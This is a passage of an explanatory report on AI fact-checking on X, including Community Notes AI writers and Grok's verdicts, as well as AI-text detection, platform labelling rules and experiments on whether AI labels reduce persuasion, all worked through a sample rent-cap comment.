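Detectors and watermarks can at best help identify who wrote the comment on rent caps. Other software checks the claims in a text, whoever wrote them. AI writes more than half of the correction notes that readers see on X (formerly Twitter), and users can ask the built-in chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. Raters like the AI-written notes at least as much as human-written ones. But Grok's verdicts matched those of professional fact-checkers less than 60% of the time, and replies in a thread almost never get a note.

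### From a comment to a verdict

An automated checker typically extracts the claims from a text, searches for evidence about each one, compares the claim with the evidence and gives a verdict. For the 77,000-person experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the claims and a version of it with web search for the other steps. The second model also had to justify each rating briefly and link to any sources it used.

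The sample comment would probably cause trouble at several points:

| Claim | Extract | Search | Compare | Reasonable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits fell 31% after the 2019 cap | Works, but the place is missing | Stuck until someone supplies the place | Easy with official figures | True or false, once the place is known |
| A 2022 study of 4,100 buildings found repairs down by a fifth | Works | May find nothing | Impossible without the study | "Not found", which is different from "false" |
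| The minister admitted this in March 2023 | Works only if the software can tell what "this" means | Possible once the country is known | Depends on what "this" means | May be true on one reading and false on another |
| The writer managed 60 flats | Depends on the definition of a claim | Finds nothing | Impossible | Uncheckable |

The most serious omission in the comment is the place. A poorly designed system might assume the comment refers to a well-known city that capped rents in 2019 and check the figure against the wrong statistics. People in the thread may have already named the city, so the software needs to read the earlier posts too.

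The rating scale is another problem. As Hackenburg and colleagues describe it, the scale runs from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate) and has no separate value for a claim that nobody can check, so the claim about the 60 flats would still have to get a number.

### What a correlation of 0.84 means for one claim

The two professional fact-checkers who rated the accuracy of 198 messages for Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the claims in each message. Their claim counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, and their accuracy ratings at 0.84. This agreement is good enough for averages over thousands of conversations, where random errors mostly cancel out.

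It leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single text. Suppose that both sets of ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 100, which gives a standard deviation of about 29 points. Someone who used the software's rating to predict the professionals' rating would then typically be off by

29 × √(1 − 0.84²) ≈ 16 points

If the software rated a message at 60, the professionals could plausibly have rated it anywhere from about 30 to 90. These ratings are for whole messages, which contained up to ten claims, so the error for a single claim is probably larger.

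The choice of messages also raised the correlation. The researchers selected messages whose accuracy was spread evenly across the scale, which is a sensible way to test all of it, but most messages in the experiment were fairly accurate. If the ratings had varied half as much, with errors of the same size, the correlation would have been only about 0.6. Correlation also doesn't measure constant bias, so software that rated every message 20 points too high would have the same correlation.

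### How X decides which notes to show

Community Notes lets volunteers attach short, sourced notes to misleading posts on X. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X makes a note public only if people with different points of view find it helpful, so a simple majority isn't enough.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, describe the algorithm behind this rule. In simplified form, it treats each rating as a sum:

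rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates all of these values from the ratings, without any data on raters' politics, but the viewpoint number closely matches the left-right divide. If left-leaning raters rate a note highly and right-leaning raters rate it poorly, the last term accounts for the ratings and the note's helpfulness value stays low. If both sides rate it highly, only a high helpfulness value can account for the ratings, and the note appears once that value passes a threshold.

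The rule therefore selects for agreement and only indirectly for accuracy, since people on both sides could agree on something false. The selected notes do seem to be reliable, at least on a subject with good sources. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines found 97% of them entirely accurate.

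### AI notes against human notes

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post users had flagged, Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. It wrote no note for 29.0% of the posts because readers probably wouldn't find them misleading, and none for another 6.9% because there wasn't enough evidence.

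The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of the same posts. X labeled the system's notes as AI-written. In all, 42,521 people gave 108,169 ratings.

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from left-leaning raters | 80% | 68% |
| "Helpful" ratings from neutral raters | 90% | 77% |
| "Helpful" ratings from right-leaning raters | 73% | 67% |
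| Median number of ratings per note | 22 | 51 |
| Notes that X showed publicly | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes that ended up with "not helpful" status | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The AI notes got better ratings from all three groups, yet X showed fewer of them. Li and Bakker attribute this to the AI notes arriving late. An AI writer could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, while volunteers could start at once. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first, which gave them more time to collect ratings.

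Late notes are at a disadvantage because the algorithm pulls every helpfulness estimate towards zero, and the pull matters more when there are few ratings. A simplified version is

estimated helpfulness = *h* × *n* / (*n* + *k*)

where *h* is the helpfulness that the ratings suggest, *n* is their number and *k* is the strength of the pull. With invented values of 0.5 for *h* and 10 for *k*, a note with 22 ratings gets 0.34 and an equally good note with 51 ratings gets 0.42. If the threshold were 0.4, only the second would appear.

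The data fit this explanation. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X showed 27.9% of the AI-written notes and 27.0% of the human-written ones. When Li and Bakker compared only notes written within an hour of each other, the shares were 21.6% and 22.8%. Neither difference was statistically significant, although few notes qualified for the second comparison.

The AI's lead in ratings is also smaller than it looks in the table. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the AI note got the higher rating in 54% of the rest. When the researchers compared X's helpfulness scores and gave every post equal weight, the AI note scored higher 46% of the time (95% interval 43% to 50%). The AI notes seem to have been about as good as the volunteers' notes and perhaps slightly better.

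Raters could also tick reasons for their ratings. They credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58% against 51%), but they also more often said that the AI notes weren't needed (37% against 26%), typically because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Raters called the note incorrect in 24% of critical ratings of AI notes and 23% of critical ratings of human notes. These responses are the study's only direct evidence about errors, and they come from the volunteer raters, not independent fact-checkers.

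### AI notes now often come first

AI writers have since become much faster and more common. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, they wrote about 11% of the notes rated helpful in December 2025 and 18% in early January 2026. By June, a single AI writer run by a team at X was writing 52% of the notes rated helpful, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on that team. When this AI and another writer both proposed notes on the same post, the AI's note came first 60% of the time.

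Most misleading posts still go without a visible note. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show any, and that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened.

Rebuttals in a thread are even less likely to get a visible note. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) collected posts that users had asked Grok to check in January and February 2026. Of the 5,384 that were replies to other posts, one had a visible note. On X, the sample comment would almost certainly be a reply, so it would very probably not get a visible note.

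X's rules also allow a note to appear only if it calls the post misleading. If building permits really fell 31%, a volunteer could write a note confirming the figure, but X wouldn't display it. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such confirmations on the posts that Wack and Warren studied, and none appeared.

### "@grok is this true?"

Users can tag Grok under a post or a reply to ask about it, and Grok answers in the thread. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests on X to Grok or a similar bot from the search company Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. By early 2026, Grok's median response time in Wack and Warren's sample was 59 seconds.

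Renault and colleagues had professional fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. A later version of the study used 188 posts, and Wack and Warren give its figures as 57.9% for Grok-3 and 59.3% for the professionals. In that version, Grok was about as likely to agree with a professional as a second professional was. Because the professionals also disagreed with one another, Grok's agreement rate can't be read as its accuracy rate, but it is too low for a single verdict to be treated as final. Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts, one true and the other false, on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated.

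Grok's answers are also hard to verify. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of them named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. A reader checking whether Grok was right about the permit figure would often have to repeat the search.

Of the posts that Grok labelled true or false, it labelled 51.4% true. If those labels are roughly right, people on X doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. For people who suspect every comment full of figures, a checker's ability to confirm claims may be as useful as its ability to refute them.

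There is little evidence that Grok's answers change a discussion. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025. The median answer had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Posts that attracted more questions to Grok were no more likely to receive a helpful Community Note later, but when a helpful note did appear, someone had already asked Grok about the post in 85.7% of cases.

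Correcting misinformation through Grok may draw fewer personal attacks. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 100 corrections, half written by users and half made by calling in Grok. Within a day, 72% of the users' corrections had drawn a personal attack, but none of those made through Grok had. The sample is small, and users who choose to call in Grok may be politer or pick calmer threads. Still, the gap is so large that Grok probably accounts for some of it.

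Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected how volunteer activity would have developed if X had not launched Grok. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings were all lower than projected. Other changes on X at the time could have contributed to the gap.

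### Invented studies, missing context and confident errors

Software can't search forever for an invented study either, and how much an empty search reveals depends on how many real studies it can find. Suppose that a fifth of the studies cited in a forum are invented and that the software finds 90% of the real ones. If it finds nothing, the probability that the study is invented is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%

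If it finds only 60% of the real ones, the probability drops to 38%. The second case may be more realistic for housing policy, where much of the research is in reports by consultants and city offices. "I found no such study" is an honest verdict in both cases, and "false" would be an overstatement.

Software can check an invented quotation more easily if the writer gives exact words, because it can search transcripts for them. The sample comment is harder to check because it only paraphrases the minister.

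Invented sources are easiest to catch when they come with a link. Miller and colleagues explain that before an AI writer can publish notes on X, at least 95% of its test notes must have links that lead to a working page. This requirement catches made-up addresses, but not real pages that don't support the claim. For posts with pictures or video, X's own AI writer also compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the source. A similar comparison could test whether a cited study contains the figure attributed to it. None of these evaluations measured how often a checker catches invented studies. A good test would mix invented studies with real but obscure ones, so that a checker couldn't do well by doubting everything it fails to find.

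Checking claims one by one can make a true but misleading figure more misleading, because a reader may take "true" as support for the whole argument. A Community Note can add missing context, such as the fact that permits had fallen just as far in cities without a rent cap. Wack and Warren found that 37.4% of the notes X displayed on posts Grok had judged true addressed framing, context, outdated information or minor details rather than the main claim. But only 1.6% of the posts Grok judged true had a visible note of any kind.

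When there is no evidence online, the right response is to give no verdict. Grok declined or avoided giving one on 2.1% of the posts it answered, and gave a mixed answer on another 20.0%. Li and Bakker's AI note writer dropped 6.9% of posts for lack of evidence. The comparison is rough because the two systems had different posts and tasks, but Grok seems unlikely to withhold a verdict when it lacks evidence.

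Models can still make confident errors when they search the web. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had already checked. The models weren't reliable even with web search and extended reasoning, but they did better when the researchers supplied selected evidence. The task was strict because the models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire" (Stanford Cyber Policy Center, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*). For the comment on rent caps, the result suggests giving the software the official permit table instead of letting it search for one.

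### Do AI fact-checks help readers?

In an early experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw ChatGPT's verdict on each headline: true, false or unsure. ChatGPT recognised most of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not reliably help people tell true from false. In some cases, people trusted true headlines less or believed dubious ones more.

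More recent results are better. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks still helped readers tell true from false when they knew about AI's role. However, Republicans and Democrats in Renault and colleagues' experiment reacted differently from each other when told that a verdict came from Grok, but not when told it came from Perplexity.

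The simplest explanation for these differing results is that readers tend to follow the verdict, whether it is right or wrong. The ChatGPT experiment first appeared in 2023, and models have improved much since. But verdicts that help readers on average can still mislead them about claims that software handles badly, such as a local permit figure that few websites mention.

### The cost of checking

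In the contest with champion debaters, the AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. If each claim took five minutes to check, a person would need about three hours to check them all. The AI wrote each of its six or seven replies in less than a second, so checking its claims would take well over a thousand times as long as writing them.

Human debaters create much less fact-checking work. Hackenburg and colleagues report that coaching raised the debaters' number of claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies four or five claims per conversation after coaching. Checking those would take about 23 minutes, less than three times the almost nine minutes the debaters spent writing.

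Software can remove most of the time spent searching. If it takes a minute per claim, as Grok does per post, it can check all 37 claims at once in about a minute. But somebody still has to deal with its errors. Suppose that 30% of the claims are inaccurate, as in the most persuasive conversations of the 77,000-person experiment, and that the software correctly judges 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones. It would flag about ten of the eleven false claims, along with two or three true ones. A person who rechecked only the flagged claims would miss one false claim and would need about an hour instead of three, while the AI could write another 37 claims in a few seconds.

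Community Notes on X are now limited more by rating than by writing, because volunteers still have to read and judge the notes, and X can't add volunteers as easily as it can add notes. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings before it can appear, and 54% of the notes still waiting for a decision have fewer. Miller and colleagues therefore designed their AI writer to save raters' time. It predicts which posts are worth a note and deletes its own notes when early ratings look poor. It produced 52% of the visible notes using 22% of all ratings.

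Corrections also have to reach the people who read the original claim. An answer with 44 views does little to correct a comment that thousands have seen, and few readers would work through a list of 37 verdicts. Automated checking therefore reduces the imbalance much more for someone who wants to know whether a comment is accurate than for someone who wants to correct it in public.

The checker could hand some of the remaining work back to the writer. Asking "Which city, and what is the study called?" takes a few seconds. If the writer answers, the checker can skip the slowest part of the search, and the software no longer has to guess the place. If the writer doesn't answer, the study may still be real, but other readers can see that nobody has provided it.

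## Platform disclosure rules and the effect of AI labels

Few large platforms ask people who post comments whether AI wrote them, though most people could answer in a second. Facebook, YouTube and TikTok have disclosure rules for realistic pictures, sound or video, but these don't cover written comments. Labeling AI-written comments might not make them much less persuasive. In the main experiment on this question, messages with an AI label persuaded people about as well as the same messages without one.

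### What a commenter has to disclose

The table shows how the rules of late 2026 would apply to the sample comment on rent caps if a model had written it.

| Site | What a poster must disclose | The sample comment |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Depends on the forum; r/changemyview banned undisclosed AI at the time of the Zurich experiment | Only where the forum requires it |
| X | No general duty; the "Made with AI" label launched as optional | No duty |
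| Facebook | Realistic AI images, video and audio | No duty |
| YouTube | Realistic AI video and audio, and AI-generated music | No duty |
| TikTok | Realistic AI images, audio and video | No duty |
| Substack | Nothing, but readers can scan texts of more than 100 words | No duty, and too short to scan |

Under YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, creators must disclose AI video that makes a real person appear to say something they never said, but they don't have to disclose that AI wrote or improved their script. Suppose the housing minister in the sample comment never made the admission. A realistic AI video of the minister making it would need a label. But a campaigner could mislead viewers about the same fact without a label by reading to the camera an AI-written script that says the minister made the admission.

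Facebook makes a similar distinction. In the spring of 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, required AI labels for realistic video and realistic-sounding audio, including short videos with a realistic AI voiceover. The retired property manager would need a label if she wrote every word herself and had an AI voice read them over footage of her flats, but not if she pasted a comment that a model had written from start to finish. Meta did not require labels for images then, but its December rules do.

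TikTok (2023) asked people to label AI content that contains realistic images, audio or video, and GearBriefly's *TikTok AI Labels* (2026) reports the same wording on the company's help pages in May 2026. GearBriefly suggests that creators ask whether a viewer could mistake the material for real people, events or evidence. A viewer could mistake an invented housing study for real evidence, but TikTok's rule doesn't cover the study if it appears only in writing.

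EU DisinfoLab (2023), which studies disinformation, had already identified this gap, finding that platforms' policies dealt mainly with images and video and often left out AI-generated text. The first rules for political advertising had the same focus. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would tell viewers when a political ad contained AI-generated imagery, and that Google would require advertisers to disclose AI-altered voices or imagery.

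Part of the reason is probably technical. Many image and video tools attach a record of a file's origin, often in a format called C2PA, which a platform can read on upload. A pasted comment has no file to carry such a record. Labeling text is also difficult because so many people use AI to help them write. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), X's head of product, Nikita Bier, has said that much of the AI text on the site comes from real people using models to communicate, not from bots. If all of it had to be labeled, the rule would apply to many people who only wanted help with their grammar.

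### Rules about behaviour

Some of X's rules could apply to an AI-written comment, but they govern how an account behaves, not who or what wrote the text. X's *Authenticity* (2025) prohibits bulk unsolicited replies, several accounts posting substantially similar content, and "manufactured identities" used to deceive. One person may run up to ten accounts if the accounts have different purposes.

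A campaigner who used 30 accounts to post reworded versions of the same argument against rent caps would break several of these rules, even if a human wrote every version. Someone who posted one AI-written rebuttal a day from their own account would probably break none. The sentence "I managed 60 flats under the cap" is a borderline case, because the policy's examples of fake personas cover photos, biographies and other profile information, not personal history given in a reply.

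These rules are easier to enforce than a duty to disclose AI text, since X can see how many replies an account sends and how similar they are. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* that in October 2026 the company also began testing whether humans run the accounts it suspects of being bots. Such a check could stop someone from running dozens of accounts unattended, but it wouldn't stop a person from pasting in a model's reply, and it wouldn't show who wrote any particular comment.

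### Automatic labels and how to contest them

X launched its "Made with AI" label in March 2026. Users can switch it on with a flag icon before or after posting, but Roboin Blog (2026), a small technology blog, noted that it was optional and that X hadn't officially announced when to use it. Social Media Today had expected X to make it compulsory. But 404 Media (2026) reported that people who shared AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they were AI-generated would lose their share of X's revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again. The posts could stay up, and the penalty didn't affect people who earned nothing from X.

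X also began to add labels itself. In Roboin Blog's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (2026), the blogger uploaded several images and found that X labelled some but not others, regardless of whether they carried C2PA data. Users couldn't remove the labels X added.

The labels that X presented in November 2026 would address part of this problem. According to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026), they show how a post's author used AI and why X's automated system flagged the post. The author can then dispute the specific reason, and X can use authors' responses to improve the system. Everyone who sees the post also sees the label, and Hutchinson expects this could make people less likely to share the post.

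X has shown only examples, and it is unclear whether a written reply without a picture could trigger such a label. X would also have difficulty explaining a label on text. For an image, it can point to the file's C2PA data or to an altered part of the picture, but for a 43-word comment it would have to rely on the wording. Classifiers such as Pangram can't identify which words caused a high score, so the comment's author would have nothing specific to dispute.

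YouTube automatically adds AI labels to some videos, and in most cases the creator can remove the label by answering "No" to the question about AI use. This lets creators correct false labels, but it also lets dishonest creators remove accurate ones. Creators can't remove the label if the video was made with YouTube's own AI tools or has C2PA data, or if a human reviewer applied the label.

Since 2 December 2026, Facebook has not recommended posts in which it detects unlabelled realistic AI visuals or audio. According to *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026), the person who posted the content gets a notice and can add the label or ask for a review. Facebook restricts the whole profile or page after repeated failures to disclose. *Meta Blocks Unlabelled Photorealistic AI Images From Instagram Recommendations* (Puri, 2026) describes the same approach on Instagram. Someone whose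 real photograph is flagged may find it quicker to accept the AI label than to wait for a review, so some of the resulting labels will probably be wrong.

Many realistic AI videos and images are also likely to escape these systems. In May 2026, the Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that Meta's methods for labelling AI video were "neither robust nor comprehensive enough". These methods relied on users disclosing AI use or on someone referring the video to Meta's policy team. Straight Arrow's *Substack’s new AI-detection tool has some critics worried about false flags* cites a Reuters report that Meta's detection feature missed more than half of the images made with Meta's own software. Machine-written text from an unknown source should be harder for a company to detect than images made with its own software.

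### Scanning on Substack

Substack, a newsletter platform, is the only one of the six sites in the table known to give every reader a detector for text. The detector uses Pangram and covers posts, short notes, replies and comments. According to *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature* (McPhee, 2026), it applies to posts published after 4.30pm on 21 July 2026. A reader selects "scan for AI text" from a menu and gets an estimate of the percentage of the text that is AI-written.

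Substack's AI detection tool shows its result only to the person who requested the scan, not as a public label. The text must be longer than 100 words, according to The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’*. A Substack spokesperson told 404 Media, for *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*, that the scans don't affect which posts the site promotes. But a reader can publish a screenshot of the result.

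Substack writers can scan their own drafts, report a result they think is mistaken, have it removed, or turn off scanning for a particular post. Substack at first required them to scan a post before turning scanning off, but dropped this requirement within days of complaints. haverin (2026), in *This is the Line*, objects that writers still can't turn scanning off for a whole newsletter. Readers who try to scan a protected post see the notice "AI detection unavailable", which some will probably take as a sign that the writer has something to hide. That inference is unreliable, because haverin, for example, turns scanning off in protest at AI detectors and openly says they use AI in their writing.

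Pangram estimates that it wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000. At that rate, a writer who publishes 100 posts has about a 1% chance of at least one false flag. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter and writing coach, told her followers that a single false accusation can do almost irreversible damage to a writer's reputation. The writer Freddie deBoer published a critique of Pangram two days before Substack's announcement. Tech Trenches points out that the announcement opened with a quotation from deBoer about wanting human art but didn't link to his critique.

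Even a correct result can mislead readers about how AI was used. A scan rated an op-ed in African Tech Roundup "Fully Human-Written", although its writer had researched it with two AI tools and had Claude edit it. If the property manager asked a model to find the permit statistics and then wrote the comment herself, a detector would also be right to call the wording human, but its result wouldn't show that the 31% came from a model. That figure is the part of the comment most likely to be wrong.

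Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told CJR (2026), "we're detecting whether something is an android or a human." That distinction fits an account that no human supervises, but not the people who objected most. One of them, Monica Hebert, is 70 and uses AI tools in her writing. She wrote that a detector can't show readers who had the original thought or who lived the experience.

Substack also lets writers add a statement called "How I make this", which appears whenever someone scans their work. One writer says there that English is not their first language and that they use AI as a copy editor: "It shapes the prose, never the substance." Nobody can verify this from the text, but it describes how the writer used AI, which a percentage doesn't. Sam Illingworth, a professor who called the scanner a return of the witch hunt, liked the statements because they start a conversation between writer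 and reader instead of beginning with suspicion.

### The work left to moderators

On Reddit, volunteer moderators enforce most of the forums' own rules. Travis Lloyd, Joseph Reagle and Mor Naaman interviewed 15 of them in 2023 about AI-generated posts. The moderators had no reliable detector and relied on time-consuming rules of thumb that were often wrong. Agreeing with their communities on what was acceptable helped them limit the disruption somewhat. Naaman still considers detection a losing battle, arguing that if readers run posts through detectors, writers will do so first and rework whatever gets flagged.

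The Zurich experiment showed that a disclosure rule achieves little if moderators can't find violations. Looking for them by hand would take far more time than most volunteer moderators have.

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 comments a day, of which 100 are AI-written, and a moderator recognises them about as well as the people who debated GPT-4. The moderator would suspect 75 of the AI comments and 432 of the 900 human ones. Checking the account history behind all 507 at five minutes each would take 42 hours, and a moderator with one free hour a day could check 12.

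A moderator could save time by checking only the comments that users report. But this selection would not necessarily be fairer, since users may report people because they disagree with them.

An account's history usually gives moderators the evidence they can best defend. If an account claims to be a landlord on Monday and a tenant on Thursday, the moderator can show its owner both comments. If a comment cites "a 2022 study," moderators can also ask for the study's name, and a forum could remove figures if the writer refuses to give a source. Moderators can enforce such a rule without establishing who wrote the comment.

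People who use AI to translate or edit are the hardest group for a simple ban to handle. If the property manager has a model translate her comment from Polish, a rule against all AI text excludes her, although her facts and experience are real. A rule against *undisclosed* AI lets her take part if she adds a line about the translation. If she leaves it out, moderators can ask her to add it instead of removing her comment. But honest people are the most likely to comply, so she may face questions about her AI use that a campaigner who also used AI avoids by not disclosing it.

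### The same message with and without a label

Labels might be worth the extra work if they made AI-written arguments less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. GPT-4o wrote one message in favour of each of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers corrected factual errors but otherwise left the text unchanged.

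Each participant rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read the message and rated their support again. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that an expert AI model had written the message, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about its author. The text was identical in all three groups.

Support rose by 9.74 points on average. This is a before-and-after change, not a comparison with people who read nothing, so it isn't directly comparable with the persuasive effects in the 77,000-person experiment. The differences between the labels are easier to interpret:

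| Comparison | Difference in persuasion (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to +1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to +0.80 |
| AI label against human label, only people who believed the label | −1.82 | −3.74 to +0.10 |
| AI label against human label, older people | −3.13 | −5.80 to −0.46 |

Gallegos and colleagues consider the first row the most relevant to policy, because human-written text would normally have no label. Its estimate is almost exactly zero, but the interval includes a loss of up to about 1.7 points, so at worst the label might have removed nearly a fifth of the message's effect.

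The AI label changed the beliefs of only about 64 in every 100 people. Among people who saw no label, 31% already thought that AI had written the message, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. With the label, 94.6% believed it was AI. If the label's entire effect came through the people whose beliefs it changed, the overall average loss of 1.73 points would mean an average loss of about 2.7 points (1.73 / 0.64) among them. Even this pessimistic estimate is well below the 9.74 points that the message gained.

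A small effect could still exist. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a 3-point difference. Judging by the width of the intervals, a study would need about 11,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. The three comparisons with the human label all lean towards a penalty for AI, which may mean that people give a human expert a little extra credit.

The result for older people is more tentative. The paper's abstract describes the findings as robust across age, which doesn't fit well with the 3.13-point difference in its results. Of the five personal characteristics the researchers looked at, only age had a clear effect, and it was only just statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.044). The comparison is again with a human expert, so it doesn't show that older readers would resist a labelled comment more than an unlabelled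 one.

Labels also did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. So the X label may do less to discourage sharing than Hutchinson expects, at least when the text is the whole post.

### Results that point the other way

Other experiments did find that people penalise AI, and the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews several of them. In one, people judged arguments with an AI label to be significantly less persuasive than identical arguments attributed to humans, especially to human experts. In another, people disliked vaccine messages by GPT-3 when they knew the source, although the messages were effective. In a third, people rated an AI adviser as less competent, but they thought no worse of its advice and were just as willing to use it. The survey also includes a study in which labels made little difference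 when a model had tailored the messages to the reader's personality.

These findings appear to conflict partly because the experiments measured different things. A person can rate an argument as unpersuasive and still move towards its conclusion, or think little of a source and still accept its advice. Gallegos and colleagues measured change in opinion, which is the more useful measure for judging whether labels protect readers from being persuaded. There is stronger evidence that labels reduce trust in the writer than that they reduce persuasion.

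Gallegos and colleagues cite work by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, who found that people distrust headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines are true or humans wrote them. Readers assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely. A label on the property manager's translated comment could cause the same misunderstanding, and people might reject a correct permit figure because a model had translated the comment.

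The effect of a label probably also depends on the kind of argument. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that logical, fact-based messages may be especially resistant to labels, because a fact seems credible whoever presents it. They expect labels to weaken messages that sound personal and human more. The sample comment contains both kinds of content. A reader might accept "building permits fell 31%" from a machine, but "I managed 60 flats" hardly makes sense next to an AI label unless the writer explains that a model only edited the comment. No experiment described here labelled a comment like this one, and most people had no firm opinion about the four policies in the study by Gallegos and colleagues. Readers who already dislike an argument might use the label as an excuse to dismiss it.

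### What a missing label seems to mean

Labeling some comments could also change how people read the unlabeled ones. In research on fact-checking, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that people rated false headlines without a warning as more accurate when other false headlines carried one. They may have assumed that someone had checked the headlines without warnings too.

AI labels might make unlabelled text seem human in the same way. Suppose that 20% of the comments in a thread are AI-written, that half of these carry a label and that no human comment does. Of every 100 comments, 90 are unlabelled, and ten of those are AI-written. An unlabelled comment therefore has an 11% chance of being AI-written, compared with 20% without labels. If only one AI comment in ten carries a label, the chance falls only to about 18%.

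On most platforms, labelling AI-written text is voluntary or doesn't exist, so a missing label is almost no evidence that a person wrote the comment. Readers used to seeing labels on AI videos may not realise this, since few will know that the same platform's rules don't cover written comments.

A missing label is not evidence that a comment is true. If labels make readers suspicious of marked comments and relaxed about the rest, people who post inaccurate comments without disclosing AI use would benefit most.

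The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues can't show whether this happens, because each participant read only one message. A suitable test would show people a whole thread and randomly vary whether none, some or all of the AI-written comments were labelled. Researchers would then compare how human and how accurate the unlabelled comments seemed in each version. To measure the two effects separately, the thread would need human comments of similar quality and false claims from both humans and AI.

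### Knowing whom one is arguing with

Much of the case for disclosure would hold even if labels didn't make text less persuasive. Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, quoted in Manual do Usuário's *I don’t really like the “Human-made” badging trend*, argues that the problem is "a mismatch between a reader's expectation and reality", rather than AI or bad writing. The reader pays attention to a text because they believe somebody thought about it, when nobody did. Best calls this "Claudefishing", after catfishing, where someone pretends to be another person online. The reader has a reason to object even if every fact was correct and their opinion didn't change.

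The complaint is stronger in an argument than in a newsletter. Someone may spend 20 minutes looking up permit statistics for a reply, hoping to convince the other person or thinking that a real landlord deserves a proper answer. If a model writes the other account's comments and the account's owner doesn't read the exchange, the reply can't convince the owner, though other readers may still benefit.

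Readers also use comments to judge what other people think. Bier has said that people come to X to find out what its users really think. Thirty comments against rent caps are evidence of how landlords feel if 30 landlords wrote them, but of only one opinion if they came from one campaigner's software. In the second case, the reader is misled about how many people hold the view, even if a label would not have made any of the comments less persuasive.

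Disclosure may be easier to ask for because labels have little effect on persuasion. If a label halved an argument's force, honest users of AI would have a good reason to hide their use of it. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues suggests that labeled arguments lose little persuasive force, although some readers may think less of the writer.

A bare "AI" tag serves these purposes badly because it doesn't distinguish a translation from an argument that nobody thought through. The property manager could instead add "I wrote this in Polish and a model translated it." Readers would then understand that a person had made the argument and would take responsibility for the claim about the 60 flats. But a campaigner who had invented the flats could add the same sentence, so readers would still need the account's history to decide whether to believe it.

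## Disclosure law in Europe and the United States, and what campaigns did

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required some publishers of AI-written text to label it, whatever the platform's rules. American states have passed more than two dozen laws on AI in elections, but most target deceptive content. Neither approach covers many comments like the one on rent caps, because the European rule exempts private individuals and the American laws, though they apply to almost everyone, cover little ordinary text. A study of nearly 13,000 American candidates found that they almost never disclosed their use of AI.

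### Who has which duty in Europe

The European disclosure rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the current text, which divides the duties between providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system and puts it on the European market, as Anthropic does with Claude. A *deployer* uses such a system professionally, as a newspaper might.

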